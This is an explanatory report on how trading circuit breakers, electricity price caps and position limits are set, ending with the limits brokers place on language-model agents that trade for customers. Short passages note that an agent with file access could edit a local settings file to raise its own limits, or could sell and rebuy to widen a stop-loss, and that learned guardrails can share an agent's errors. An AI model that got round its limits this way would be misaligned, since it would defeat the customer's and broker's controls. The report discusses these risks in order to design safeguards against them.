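| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
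| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The market opens at 9:30 a.m., so on 16 March it traded for one second before the halt. Most of the stocks in the index hadn't opened yet.

The equipment worked, with a few weak points. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities promptly, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But CME, the exchange for S&P 500 futures, had no automatic link to the breaker, so its staff joined a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later, after about 4,400 more contracts had traded. The MWCB Working Group also found that the whole system depended on one company's calculation of the S&P 500, with no independent backup.

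The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Its best evidence is that prices were less volatile after trading resumed. According to its summary, volatility returned to the levels of January 2020, before the crisis, but in the detailed results most stocks only settled to the level of other turbulent days that spring. Prices also tend to be most volatile just after the opening, when three of the halts occurred, so some of the calming would probably have happened anyway. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) said more modestly that the first two halts may have slowed the slide.

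The review group considered several other thresholds. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee had suggested returning to 10%, partly because of what happened in China, but the one person who served on both the subcommittee and the review group now agreed that this was unnecessary. The group also considered lowering the stock market's threshold to match the futures market's overnight limit of 5%. It decided against this because of the experience of 1997, and CME instead raised its own limit to 7%. The group rejected proposals to use a higher threshold, or none, for the first 15 minutes of trading because that is often the most volatile part of the day.

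The group accepted that "surgical precision" was impossible and kept all three values. An earlier task force had decided to recommend changes only where it found a specific fault. This is a reasonable policy for a threshold that thousands of firms have built into their systems, although it would also have kept 8% if that had been the existing threshold. By 2021 the case for keeping 7% was stronger than the original case for choosing it, because traders had learned what happens at that level and futures used it too. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022, and the exchanges must now send it an analysis after any halt.

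The members were exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading and investment firms. They knew the system well but were reviewing rules that they or their colleagues had written.

### Does a halt attract the price?

The main theoretical objection to circuit breakers is the magnet effect. As the price approaches a threshold, traders who fear being locked in sell early, and their selling makes a halt more likely.

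*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models how traders respond to the prospect of a halt. In the model, a trader can spread trades over time to limit their effect on the price. When a halt becomes likely, the trader moves later trades forward in case the halt prevents them. This makes prices more volatile and a halt more probable. If a second market stays open during the halt, trading can also move there.

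*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result by comparing the same model market with and without a breaker. Optimistic investors in the model borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. While the market is open, the optimists can reduce their debts gradually as prices fall. During a halt they can't, so they have to repay before it starts or risk ruin. The pessimists end up setting the price when trading halts. Because everyone expects this, the price reacts more strongly to bad news as the threshold gets closer.

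If traders react to an approaching threshold in a way that raises volatility, even a moderate reaction could cause many extra halts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the market is 2% above its threshold and volatility for the rest of the day is 1%. By the formula used for China, the chance of a halt is about 5%. If the approach of the threshold doubles volatility to 2%, the chance rises to 32%.

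An earlier abstract of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), says that a breaker harms investors if they mostly trade to share risk but can help them if they mostly speculate irrationally. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) says that some crashes resemble bank runs, with people selling only because they expect others to sell. Halts are the standard tool against such runs, but this paper too notes that it is often unclear how to design them well.

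The most detailed measurements come from the SEC staff's study of October 1997. The effective spread in this table is roughly the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it.

| Period on 27 October 1997 | Average fall per minute, S&P 500 stocks | Effective spread |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01% | 10.6 cents |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m., before the first halt | 0.03% | 12.9 cents |
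| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m., before the second halt | 0.10% | 18.1 cents |

Prices fell ten times faster before the second halt than in the morning, and nearly all the firms said that the second threshold had a strong magnet effect. The staff were more cautious because the decline hadn't sped up steadily as the threshold approached, and they couldn't tell from one event whether the threshold or the bad news had caused the faster fall. The evidence of a magnet effect at the first threshold was even weaker. The Dow had come within seven points of that threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, and there was no rush of trading just before the halt.

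Studies of halts also have a selection problem. If researchers look only at days when the market reached the threshold, they will always find a fall leading up to it, whether or not there is a magnet effect. They need to include near misses, such as 11 March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and went no further. Ideally, they would also compare the approach to 7% with similar falls in years when the threshold was 10%.

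Researchers disagree about whether March 2020 showed a magnet effect, in which prices fall faster as they near a halt threshold. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices seemed to do this. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, mainly because prices kept falling after the halts and so didn't seem tied to 7%. But the theory is about prices before a halt, and the 7% breaker can trigger only once a day, so it could no longer attract prices after the halt. The three early halts provide little evidence either way, since traders had at most six minutes to react. Only the halt of 18 March followed a long decline.

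Global Trading reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, compared trading in stocks near the S&P 500's cutoff before and after the halts. Market conditions generally improved afterwards. Traders also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and the federation interprets this as evidence against a magnet effect. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because prices can fall faster when buyers leave, even without a rush to sell. Some firms also held back in 1997, and many of them had been buying earlier in the day.

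The evidence is strongest against a second threshold that is close to the first and ends the trading day, as in 1997 and in China. There is little evidence that a single 15-minute pause at 7% does harm. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model, but this result is theoretical and gives only weak support for replacing a working rule.

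In 1997 the SEC staff found that firms with quantitative trading models hadn't included the possibility of a halt and couldn't add it in time, so the models kept trading as usual as the market neared the threshold. A learned agent could behave differently. If it were trained in a simulator that includes halts, and penalized for holding positions it can't sell, it could learn to sell before a halt. If many firms trained their agents this way, the magnet effect would probably get stronger. Real data alone would teach an agent little about halts, because the four in March 2020 and the two in October 1997 provide very few examples.

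### How European venues choose their halts

The EU has no equivalent of the 7% rule. Each trading venue sets its own halt thresholds for each instrument. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on trading venues, these thresholds must take account of how easily the instrument trades, how the market is organized and who uses it. Guidelines from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, add factors such as past volatility, which venues should assess with a sound statistical method.

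Many venues check each order against two reference prices: the last trade, to catch a sudden jump, and usually the last auction price, which stays fixed for hours, to catch a slow slide. Together, the two checks do for a single stock what the US divides between Limit Up-Limit Down and the market-wide breakers. If the auction price is €50 and the last trade was at €46, a trade at €45 is 2.2% below the last trade but 10% below the auction price. A 3% band around the last trade would allow it, but an 8% band around the auction price would halt trading.

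In April 2025 ESMA proposed a more detailed standard, RTS 7a. According to *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies, New SI ITS*, by the law firm CMS, venues would have to use trading halts, price collars or similar mechanisms and follow set principles when calibrating them. They would also have to publish certain information about their circuit breakers and report to national regulators on a standard form. Venues would still choose the threshold values themselves, much as trading firms do under US and British rules.

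This flexibility suits a market where a large bank's shares and a tiny company's need very different bands. It also makes the thresholds harder to compare, though the standard form should help. If a venue publishes its threshold, a firm can set its own collar inside it, so that the collar stops its agent's bad orders before they halt the market for everyone. But publishing the threshold also makes it possible for traders to rush to trade before a halt, which they can do only if they know roughly where it is.

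## Should a threshold stay fixed or move with the market?

The US market halt of October 1997 came too early because its threshold was a fixed number of index points, which had become a smaller percentage of the index as share prices rose. For each of its own limits, a trading firm can either set a fixed number or use a formula that recalculates the number as prices, volatility or volume change.

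### A fixed number or a formula

A fixed order limit of 20,000 shares is easy to remember and to audit. If the limit moves, an auditor who finds a large order first has to reconstruct the limit from the market data the wrapper had at that moment.

The agent also can't influence a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is instead 2% of the shares traded so far that day. If other traders have exchanged 900,000 shares and the agent has bought 100,000, the limit is 20,000, and a tenth of it comes from the agent's own trading. Two agents at the same firm that happened to trade with each other could raise it much further.

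But a fixed threshold can become looser or tighter in effect as the market changes. If daily volume in the $50 stock drops from 1,000,000 shares to 200,000, an order for 20,000 shares goes from 2% of a day's trading to 10%.

A firm can get some of the advantages of both fixed and moving limits by recalculating the limit on the first of each month and keeping it fixed in between. That works well for volume, which usually changes slowly, but less well for volatility, which can double in a day.

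### When many limits tighten at once

The loss budget used earlier allowed a position of 25,000 shares, on the assumption that the firm could tolerate losing $250,000 in a 20% fall. Suppose the firm defines that fall as ten times the daily volatility σ:

$$\text{position limit} = \frac{\$250{,}000}{\$50 \times 10\sigma}$$

With a volatility of 2%, the limit is 25,000 shares. If volatility doubles to 4%, the limit drops to 12,500, and an agent that holds the maximum has to sell half its shares. If 40 firms use the same formula and all hold the maximum, together they have to sell 500,000 shares, or half a normal day's volume. By the square-root law, this would push the price down by about 2.8%. That fall adds to the original market shock and can raise measured volatility again, tightening the limits further.

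Many banks limit value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. Value at risk grows with both the size of a position and its volatility, so a limit on it works much like this formula. The best-known case of forced selling under such limits happened in Japan in 2003. Between June and early September, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from below 0.5% to above 1.4%, enough to cut the price of such a bond by roughly 8%. As volatility rose, many banks hit their limits and sold at the same time. Economic news was also improving, so yields would probably have risen somewhat anyway.

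Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found a similar pattern among large US banks around the 2008 crisis. The banks kept value at risk roughly in proportion to their capital, so they shrank as measured risk rose. It's hard to say how much of this the limits caused, because lenders were also withdrawing money. Philippe Jorion, however, found fairly low correlations between the trading revenues of US banks, which suggests that they didn't all hold the same positions. Agents trained on the same price history may be more alike than the banks were, but this is a guess.

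One way to reduce forced selling is to put a floor under the volatility estimate. If the estimate can't go below 2%, the agent can't build up 50,000 shares during a calm spell with 1% volatility and then have to sell them when conditions return to normal.

Another option is a slow average, which spreads the selling over a year. If the formula averages the variance over 250 trading days, the volatility estimate has risen to only about 2.2% by 20 days after volatility doubles, and the limit is still about 22,500 shares. A fall of ten times the true volatility at that point would cost the firm about $450,000, far more than its budget.

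A stress-based limit always uses the worst volatility on record. If that was 4%, the limit is 12,500 shares even in calm markets, and only volatility above that level can force a sale. The drawback is that the firm holds smaller positions in quiet years. International bank capital rules added a stressed value at risk after the 2008 crisis for similar reasons.

A firm can let its order limits follow the market more freely than its position limits, because lowering an order limit doesn't force anybody to sell. When a position limit tightens, the wrapper can block new purchases at once but give the agent several days to sell the excess.

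### Europe's rising electricity ceiling

A volatility-scaled position limit tightens under stress, whereas the EU's ceiling on wholesale electricity prices loosens. In the EU's main auction, traders bid for power to be delivered the next day, and an algorithm looks for the price at which supply meets demand. In a severe shortage there may be no such price, so the algorithm needs a maximum. EU law forbids other caps on wholesale prices, and requires this one to be high enough not to restrict trade unnecessarily and to rise automatically when prices are expected to reach it.

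The current rule is *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency that coordinates energy regulators. The ceiling starts at €4,000 per megawatt-hour. It rises by €500 if the price in any one zone exceeds 70% of the ceiling (initially €2,800) in at least two trading periods, spread over at least two days within 30 days. The new ceiling takes effect after 28 days, and further spikes during that wait don't count toward another increase.

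The rule used to be much more sensitive, adding €1,000 to the ceiling after a single hour above 60% of it. EPEX SPOT's *Harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC to be set to +4,000 EUR/MWh* (2022), a notice from a power exchange, reports that two expensive hours in France in April 2022 raised the ceiling from €3,000 to €4,000 in every participating country. In August the price reached €4,000 for an hour in the Baltic states, and EPEX SPOT's *Harmonised maximum clearing price for SDAC to be set to +5,000 EUR/MWh* (2022) announced a rise to €5,000 for September. ACER then called for a revision of the rule, and the rise seems never to have happened. During the revision, Luxembourg's regulator complained that the ceiling should already have been €5,000.

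ACER's *Decision No 01/2023* (2023) explains the amendment. In a shortage lasting months, the old ceiling could rise repeatedly, faster than anyone could build power stations or learn to use less electricity. Consumers would then pay producers more for hardly any extra supply. The exchanges proposed a much stricter trigger of five hours over three days, but ACER rejected it because prices could repeatedly reach the ceiling without ever raising it. ACER chose an easier trigger and halved the step. Under the new rule, the ceiling can rise by only about €6,000 a year, however bad the shortage.

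ACER required two days because a single spike may be an accident. The €500 step is less well justified. Six national regulators wanted a smaller step, and most named €500, but ACER's argument would also support €400 or €600.

The trigger has since become easier to reach, although its wording has not changed. In 2025 the auction moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices, so two trading periods now last half an hour instead of two hours. Before the change, two regulators had asked ACER to reconsider the trigger. Eurelectric, the electricity industry's association, points out in *Amendments to the SDAC SIDC maximum and minimum clearing price methodologies* (2025) that one zone can raise the limit for all the others, and asks for a public register of triggering events.

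The ceiling also never comes down. The exchanges and several national regulators wanted it to fall after a long calm period, partly because some traders have to post collateral in proportion to it. ACER refused because EU law keeps each higher limit in force until the next increase, so two short price spikes in one country can raise the ceiling permanently.

A matching price floor applies in times of surplus, when sellers pay buyers to take electricity. According to the NEMO Committee's *Harmonised Minimum Clearing Price for SDAC to Be Set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026), very low prices for 26 April and 1 May 2026 caused the floor to drop from −€500 to −€600 per MWh, effective 28 May.

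### Texas and the $9,000 cap

Texas relies on occasional very high prices to pay for power stations, because it doesn't pay generators for being available. In early 2021 it let them offer electricity at up to $9,000 per megawatt-hour. Once a hypothetical gas plant had earned $315,000 in a year, a lower cap was meant to apply until December.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Reinstating Low System-Wide Offer Cap* (2021) shows how that lower cap failed. It was $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was greater. Gas normally costs a few dollars, so the cap was usually $2,000. During the winter storm of February 2021, gas became so expensive that the formula would have put the "low" cap above the high one, which happens once gas costs more than $180. The commission had to intervene, and the low cap is now a flat $2,000. The formula had tied the limit to a price that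 the same storm was driving up. A collar that widens with volatility has the same weakness, because the accident it should contain also widens it.

The high cap also caused trouble. S&P Global (2021) reported that some prices were as low as $1,200 on 15 February while customers were without power, so the commission ordered the grid operator, ERCOT, to set prices at $9,000. In *Texas regulators OK $5,000/MWh cap Jan. 1, replacing $9,000/MWh*, Watson (2021) puts the cost to the market at $2.9 billion, which Texas planned to spread over 30 years.

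In December 2021 the commission cut the cap to $5,000. It said that $9,000 had proved a liability, but that too low a cap would weaken customers' incentive to use less in a shortage. In its view, $5,000 "strikes the best balance" (Utility Dive, 2021). These are good reasons to choose a cap between $2,000 and $9,000, but they support $4,000 or $6,000 just as well.

Texas later added a cap that falls automatically. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting Amendments to 16 TAC §25.509*, the cap drops to $2,000 once the price has been at the high cap for 12 hours within any 24. Generators can still recover fuel and similar costs that exceed the lower cap. The lower cap lasts at least 24 hours and, in a grid emergency, until 24 hours after the emergency ends. The draft set the minimum at 72 hours, but large industrial customers wanted 120 and some utilities wanted no minimum.

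A group of electricity retailers argued for $1,500 because, by this stage, price is probably no longer what keeps power stations from running. The commission answered that $2,000 protected consumers enough and would leave fewer costs to reimburse. ERCOT found a more serious problem in the draft, which measured the average price across the system. Congestion on the power lines could hold that average just below the cap throughout an emergency, so the lower cap would never take effect. The commission removed the word "average" from the draft.

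### What a power cut costs

The usual benchmark for an electricity price ceiling is the value of lost load, the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they don't get in a power cut. If a cut costs them $20,000 per megawatt-hour, it is worth paying up to that much to avoid it, but no more. A ceiling of $10,000 would prevent a worthwhile trade at $15,000. On this argument, the ceiling should equal the value of lost load.

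ERCOT (2024) describes how the same figure sets prices before a shortage. In theory, the value of a little more spare capacity is

$$\text{probability of a power cut} \times \text{value of lost load}$$

so a 10% chance of a cut and a value of $5,000 give $500 per megawatt-hour. But Texas set the value of lost load equal to its price cap. The official value therefore went from $9,000 to $2,000 and then to $5,000 in less than a year, though it's unlikely that customers' losses changed much. A figure copied from the cap can't justify the cap.

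Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) used a survey of Texas customers to estimate the cost of a one-hour power cut at $35,685 per megawatt-hour, seven times the cap. The commission's staff preferred $30,000, because small businesses use little power but report extremely high losses. The commissioners adopted $35,685. According to Utility Dive, Commissioner Lori Cobos said the difference had no huge impact and "We have to start somewhere." Texas uses the estimate for planning but hasn't raised the cap to match. A later study for ERCOT (2025) still assumed $5,000.

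A cap far below the estimate can be reasonable. Most households never see the hourly price, so raising it doesn't make them use less power, and a generator that knows its power is indispensable can charge whatever the cap allows. In *Value of Lost Load*, Spees, Levitt and Snyder (2024) advised Alberta to choose a cap of about $2,000 to $6,000. They suggested starting near the lower end and raising the cap as more customers learn to respond to prices.

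The EU sets its price ceiling without estimating the value of lost load. ACER expects the ceiling to rise until it reaches what buyers are willing to pay. This avoids the problems of a survey, but a seller with too much market power may also cause a price spike, and the rule would still raise the ceiling.

For a trading firm, the counterpart of this estimate is the cost of a false block.

### Who may change a threshold

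A threshold that a firm raises in a crisis can stay raised for years, as happened at Citigroup. FINRA criticizes firms that change credit or capital thresholds during the day without prior approval or a written reason, and firms that don't restore thresholds after temporary increases. It recommends testing any software meant to restore them automatically.

A wrapper can build these rules into the calculation of the limit:

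```
limit = base_limit
if an approved exception exists and now < its expiry:
    limit = exception_limit
if model_version is not the approved version:
    limit = min(limit, starting_limit)
limit = min(limit, agent_limit)
```

If an exception expires automatically, nobody has to remember to end it. But suppose a risk manager raises a position limit from 25,000 shares to 40,000 until 4 p.m., and the agent still holds 35,000 when the limit drops back. The approval should specify how the agent will sell the excess 10,000. An exception that someone renews every morning is in effect a new limit, so the firm should also count renewals.

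Retraining changes the model's version, so the version check cancels the old approval. The retrained model gets the same low limit as a new agent until someone has reviewed the orders it proposes.

The last line lets the agent lower its own limit but never raise it above what people have approved. *Trading Constraints*, from the trading platform LLMTrader, describes a stricter version for stop-losses, the prices at which the platform closes a losing position. An agent may move a stop-loss closer to the current price but never move it farther away or remove it. The platform's reason is that traders usually want a looser stop-loss just when a trade is going badly.

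Tightening a stop-loss can still do harm. With a daily volatility of 2%, the chance of hitting a stop-loss 5% below the price within a day is about 1%. If the agent tightens it to 0.2%, ordinary price movements have about a 92% chance of closing the position that day. A minimum distance would prevent this. The rule against widening a stop-loss also applies only while the position is open, so an agent might sell, buy again and set a wider one. A limit on the day's total loss would still apply after the agent buys again.

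Someone also has to be able to remove a threshold that is no longer useful. The National Law Review's *FERC Rescinds the Longstanding Western Electricity Coordinating Council's Soft Price Cap* (2026) describes a cap that the US energy regulator, FERC, introduced in 2002 after a crisis in the western states. Sellers who charged more than the cap, which was $250 per megawatt-hour and later $1,000, had to justify the price or risk paying refunds. FERC abolished the cap in February 2026 because markets and monitoring had improved and the justifications had become a burden.

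### Letting a model learn the limit

Some researchers let a model learn the limit from data, as in the shields described earlier that update their risk estimates as they run. A learned limit could reflect the time of day, the order book and the news together, so it might block fewer sound orders than a simple formula.

The main objection to a learned threshold is that it may share the errors of the model it is supposed to check. Suppose an agent makes a serious error on 1% of days and its guardrail fails on 5% of days. If the two fail independently, a serious error gets through about once in 2,000 days. If the guardrail learned from the same data and fails whenever the agent does, one gets through about once in 100 days. If both learned from ten calm years, for example, both will underestimate volatility in a crisis, so the agent will propose too large a position and the guardrail will allow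 it.

The training goal can make this worse. Rewarding a model for profit on data without a disaster will push it toward ever higher limits, just as a backtest that leaves out the harm makes higher limits look better.

Training the guardrail on separate data with a different method makes it less likely to repeat the trading model's errors, although both still learn from the same market history. It is safer to keep a fixed limit and let the learned limit only tighten it. If the fixed limit is 25,000 shares, a faulty learned limit can block too many orders but can't allow one for 50,000. The firm can then compare the false blocks and missed errors under both limits with those under the fixed limit alone, and drop the learned limit if it doesn't improve the results.

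## What limits govern language-model agents that trade for customers?

A customer who lets a language model trade in a brokerage account pays for any mistakes, as a trading firm does, but depends partly on limits the broker has built, whereas the firm chooses its own. Finder, a comparison site, lists five US companies that launched such services for ordinary customers in 2026: the brokers Robinhood, Public and Webull, the finance company SoFi and the crypto exchange Coinbase.

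### How the agent places an order

The customer usually connects a model such as Claude or ChatGPT to the broker through MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard that lets a model operate other software. The broker supplies tools, which are commands the model may call. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that fetches share prices, another that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. If the customer asks the agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it drops 2% in a day, the model determines when that has happened and calls the tools.

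The warnings are soft blocks because they go to the model, so the agent can answer them itself. A broker sets the firmest limits by leaving out tools. Coinbase gives agents no tool for withdrawing money, so an agent can't send the customer's coins to a stranger by mistake. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's accounts but trade in only one.

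A spending limit in an agent's prompt is much weaker than a hard-coded one. Coinbase lets agents buy market research and suggests telling them to spend no more than 1 USDC (a digital dollar) in total, but warns that its servers don't enforce this instruction. The servers do cap each payment at 5 USDC, though an agent stuck in a loop could still spend 500 USDC in 100 payments unless another control stopped it.

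Coinbase also tested how different models handle a request to trade. Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. A customer who has only used Claude might think the exchange requires confirmation until they switch models. Weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ETH-USD instead of ETH-USDC. A list of permitted products can catch that error, but a maximum order size can't, because the size is right.

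### Five services and their numbers

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* and Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* set out those companies' terms. Webull offers two versions of its service, one of which runs on the customer's computer. The details of SoFi's service, Composer, come from Finder.

| Service | Main limit | Number, and who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The agent trades only in a separate account, and the customer approves each trade by default | The customer decides how much money to put in |
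| Public | The customer approves a set of instructions once | The agreement contains no trading limit |
| SoFi | The agent follows trading rules written in advance | The customer writes the rules |
| Coinbase | Maximum value per order and per 24 hours | The customer sets both, and there is no cap until then |
| Webull, on the customer's computer | Maximum value and quantity per order | $10,000 and 1,000 units by default, which the customer can change |
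| Webull, cloud version | The customer confirms each order in Webull's own app | No number |

Robinhood's main threshold is the account balance. In June 2026 its agents could buy and sell shares but not sell short, so a customer who didn't borrow couldn't lose more than the deposit. Robinhood warns that some options strategies can lose more than that, so the balance would be a weaker limit for an agent that used them. The product page lists no maximum order size, and without one an agent could put the whole balance into one stock at once. An attentive customer would catch this when asked to approve the order, but Robinhood acknowledges that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

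At the brokerage Public, the customer confirms the instructions at the start. Public then carries out the trades without advance notice until someone pauses the agent, and nobody can reverse a completed trade. The customer approves the rule but not how often the agent applies it. Suppose a customer wants to buy $100 of a stock once on any day when it falls 2%, but the agent checks every minute and buys each time. On a bad day it could make up to 390 purchases, worth $39,000. An order limit wouldn't help because each order is the size the customer wanted, but a daily limit or running out of cash would cap the total.

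Coinbase added such a daily limit after the launch. In June, it was still promising a maximum trade size and spending rules "soon". The daily limit covers the previous 24 hours rather than the calendar day, so an agent can't spend the full amount just before midnight and again just after. Cancelling an order or closing a position doesn't count toward the limits, so the agent can still exit a bad trade if the customer sets them too low. Coinbase refuses any order it can't value, as Citigroup's software should have done when its data feed failed.

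A market order can still cost more than its estimate, and the limits don't cover transfers between the customer's own portfolios. An agent with permission to transfer money and access to two portfolios could therefore move more money into the one it trades in.

A customer who has to pick a number for Coinbase's daily limit can start from how often they look at the account:

$$\text{daily limit} = \frac{\text{amount the customer can afford to lose}}{\text{days between checks}}$$

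Someone who can afford to lose $1,400 and checks on the agent once a week would set a daily spending limit of $200. This assumes everything the agent buys becomes worthless, which is too pessimistic for most shares but not for some crypto tokens. It also assumes the agent doesn't borrow.

Webull is the only one of the five companies that sets its own trading limits by default. Webull seems to have chosen its limit of $10,000 per order as a round number in dollars and then converted it, because the Hong Kong default, HK$80,000, is worth slightly more than $10,000. The dollar limit allows 200 shares of the $50 stock from earlier examples, and the limit of 1,000 units is tighter only for stocks under $10. A customer who has $5,000 and doesn't borrow will never reach $10,000 in one order, but a customer with $200,000 could lose it all in 20 orders because Webull has no setting for a daily total.

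These limits also run on the customer's own machine. Webull warns that an AI assistant with access to the customer's files might read a settings file stored there. If the assistant can also edit that file, it may be able to raise its own limits. Coinbase keeps its limits on its own servers, where the agent can't reach them. However, Webull's local version starts in a test mode, so the agent can't trade real money until the customer changes that setting.

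All five companies make the customer bear the loss if an agent trades badly. Finder points out that SIPC, which protects customers when a US broker fails, doesn't cover bad investment decisions. Public also limits most of its remaining liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Brokers still have to apply their own market access limits to trades in US shares, but a small account can lose everything without coming near them.

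A retail broker loses business when a limit blocks an order but loses little directly when an agent wastes a customer's money. The broker therefore has an incentive to set loose default limits or none, though a reputation for letting agents empty customers' accounts would presumably hurt it too.

### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an OpenAI employee built a crypto-trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, the bot tried to give a stranger on X a small tip and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account. Finder, which reports the incident, notes that the bot wasn't a customer of any of the five services.

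The mistake was a transfer, not a trade, so neither an order limit nor a drawdown stop would have prevented it. A ban on transfers would have, but it would also have blocked the tips the bot was supposed to give. A maximum per transfer would have worked at any value from the size of the intended tip to just under $250,000. If the tip was below $500, caps of $500, $5,000 and $50,000 would all have allowed the tip and blocked the mistake, so the accident, like Citigroup's basket, gives little basis for choosing among them.

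The type of limit matters more here. If the software had clipped the transfer to a $50,000 cap instead of refusing it, the stranger would still have received $50,000. A cap of 10% of the bot's holdings would have risen from $5,000 to $25,000 as the account grew, although the tips presumably didn't need to grow with it. After a refusal, the bot might have tried again with smaller amounts. Fifty transfers of $5,000 would also have emptied the account, so the bot needed a limit on its total transfers.

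According to the crypto company Eco, Coinbase has launched wallets for agents that let owners set one maximum for each transaction and another for a whole session. Base, a blockchain network, lets a user sign a permission that caps what an agent can move.

Finder recommends spending limits and manual approval, but says that none of its advice would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistake, since the bot used none of the platforms Finder covers and the mistake happened in seconds. That speed is a good reason not to rely on watching the account, but a limit in code checks the transfer before any money leaves, so a cap on the bot's own wallet would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

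### Why stop at 40%?

LLMTrader, a small crypto platform, permanently ends trading in an account that falls 40% below its peak. The reason in LLMTrader's *Built-in Controls* is that such an account needs a 67% gain to recover. The arithmetic is right. An account that falls from $10,000 to $6,000 has to gain $4,000, which is 67% of what is left. In general, after a drawdown of *d*, the gain needed is

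$$\frac{d}{1-d}$$

| Drawdown | Gain needed to recover | Further gain needed if the drawdown grows by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 25% | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| 40% | 67% | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 100% | 4.1 points |

The formula explains why large losses are so damaging, but it doesn't single out a threshold. The gain needed to recover rises faster and faster as the loss grows, with no abrupt change at 40%. Someone could use the same formula to defend a stop at 30%, where recovery needs a 43% gain, or at 50%, where it needs 100%.

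The 67% gain needed to recover from a 40% loss isn't a complete reason for stopping the agent, because the account needs that gain whether or not the agent keeps trading. Stopping makes sense if the customer can't afford to lose more, or if the loss is evidence that the agent trades badly. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agent trades. In a simple random-walk model, an account with an annual volatility of 20%, roughly that of a broad share portfolio, has about a 1% chance of falling 40% below its starting value within a year through bad luck alone. At a volatility of 60%, which is common in crypto, the chance is about 39%. A 40% loss is therefore a strong reason to distrust an agent that trades shares, but a weak reason to distrust one that trades crypto, as LLMTrader's agents do.

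The platform's other reasons have the same weakness. LLMTrader lets traders borrow to hold a bitcoin position worth up to five times their own money, and explains that at this level a 10% fall becomes a 50% loss. That would equally justify a cap of three or four, and the platform recommends three or less for most people. LLMTrader also pauses new trades for the rest of a session after a 10% drawdown. If every session's loss stopped at exactly 10%, it would take five such sessions in a row to reach the 40% limit. But the agent keeps its open positions during a pause, so the loss can go well past 10%.

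Another small platform, Agentic Trading, stops trading at a 15% drawdown by default and lets the person configuring the agent raise this to 50%. Agentic Trading's *Risk Controls* gives a more useful kind of reason for a different decision, removing the limit on the size of each order. That limit kept rejecting legitimate trades, and the platform already caps the total value of all positions. Anyone with the order log could check this by counting the rejections, though the platform doesn't publish a count. Without the order limit, an agent can build the largest permitted position in a single order, so the position limit now has to be low enough for the owner to withstand the loss from one bad decision.

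Agentic Trading also has a platform-wide kill switch that turns itself off after 24 hours, a choice that is harder to defend. Trading can then resume even if nobody has fixed the fault, whereas the expiry of a temporary limit increase returns trading to the safer setting.

### Limits for the whole market

A limit on each customer can't prevent many agents from making the same trade. If 10,000 customers' agents each sold $10,000 of one stock at the same moment, every order would be within Webull's default limit, but together they would sell $100 million.

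People disagree about how soon this could matter. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders think autonomous agents are far off, and expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. Retail brokers are more optimistic. In Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, the US head of the broker Moomoo estimates that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026. Both could be right, because small orders for popular shares don't depend on relationships. But both also have a stake in their predictions, since the traders want to keep their jobs and Moomoo has a product to sell.

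In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for low-risk work such as research, but warns that this could change quickly. She says agents could make a crisis more volatile if they respond to the same trigger in the same way. She asks whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, but doesn't propose a threshold for activating them.

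It is unclear what the trigger should measure. US exchanges already halt trading after a 7% fall, so a new halt would have to act earlier or stop only the AI agents. The second option would require exchanges to know which orders come from agents. Brokers could label orders that arrive through their agent connections, but they might miss homemade agents. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using Claude to build a system that trades prediction markets around the clock. Switching agents off could also make a fall worse by removing buyers, for example if agents did a fifth of all trading and many of them were buying as prices fell.

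In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee found no systemic risk yet from the way finance uses agents, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, CNA reports. It is reasonable to wait for evidence before choosing a trigger value, but labeling agents' orders could start sooner and would supply some of that evidence.

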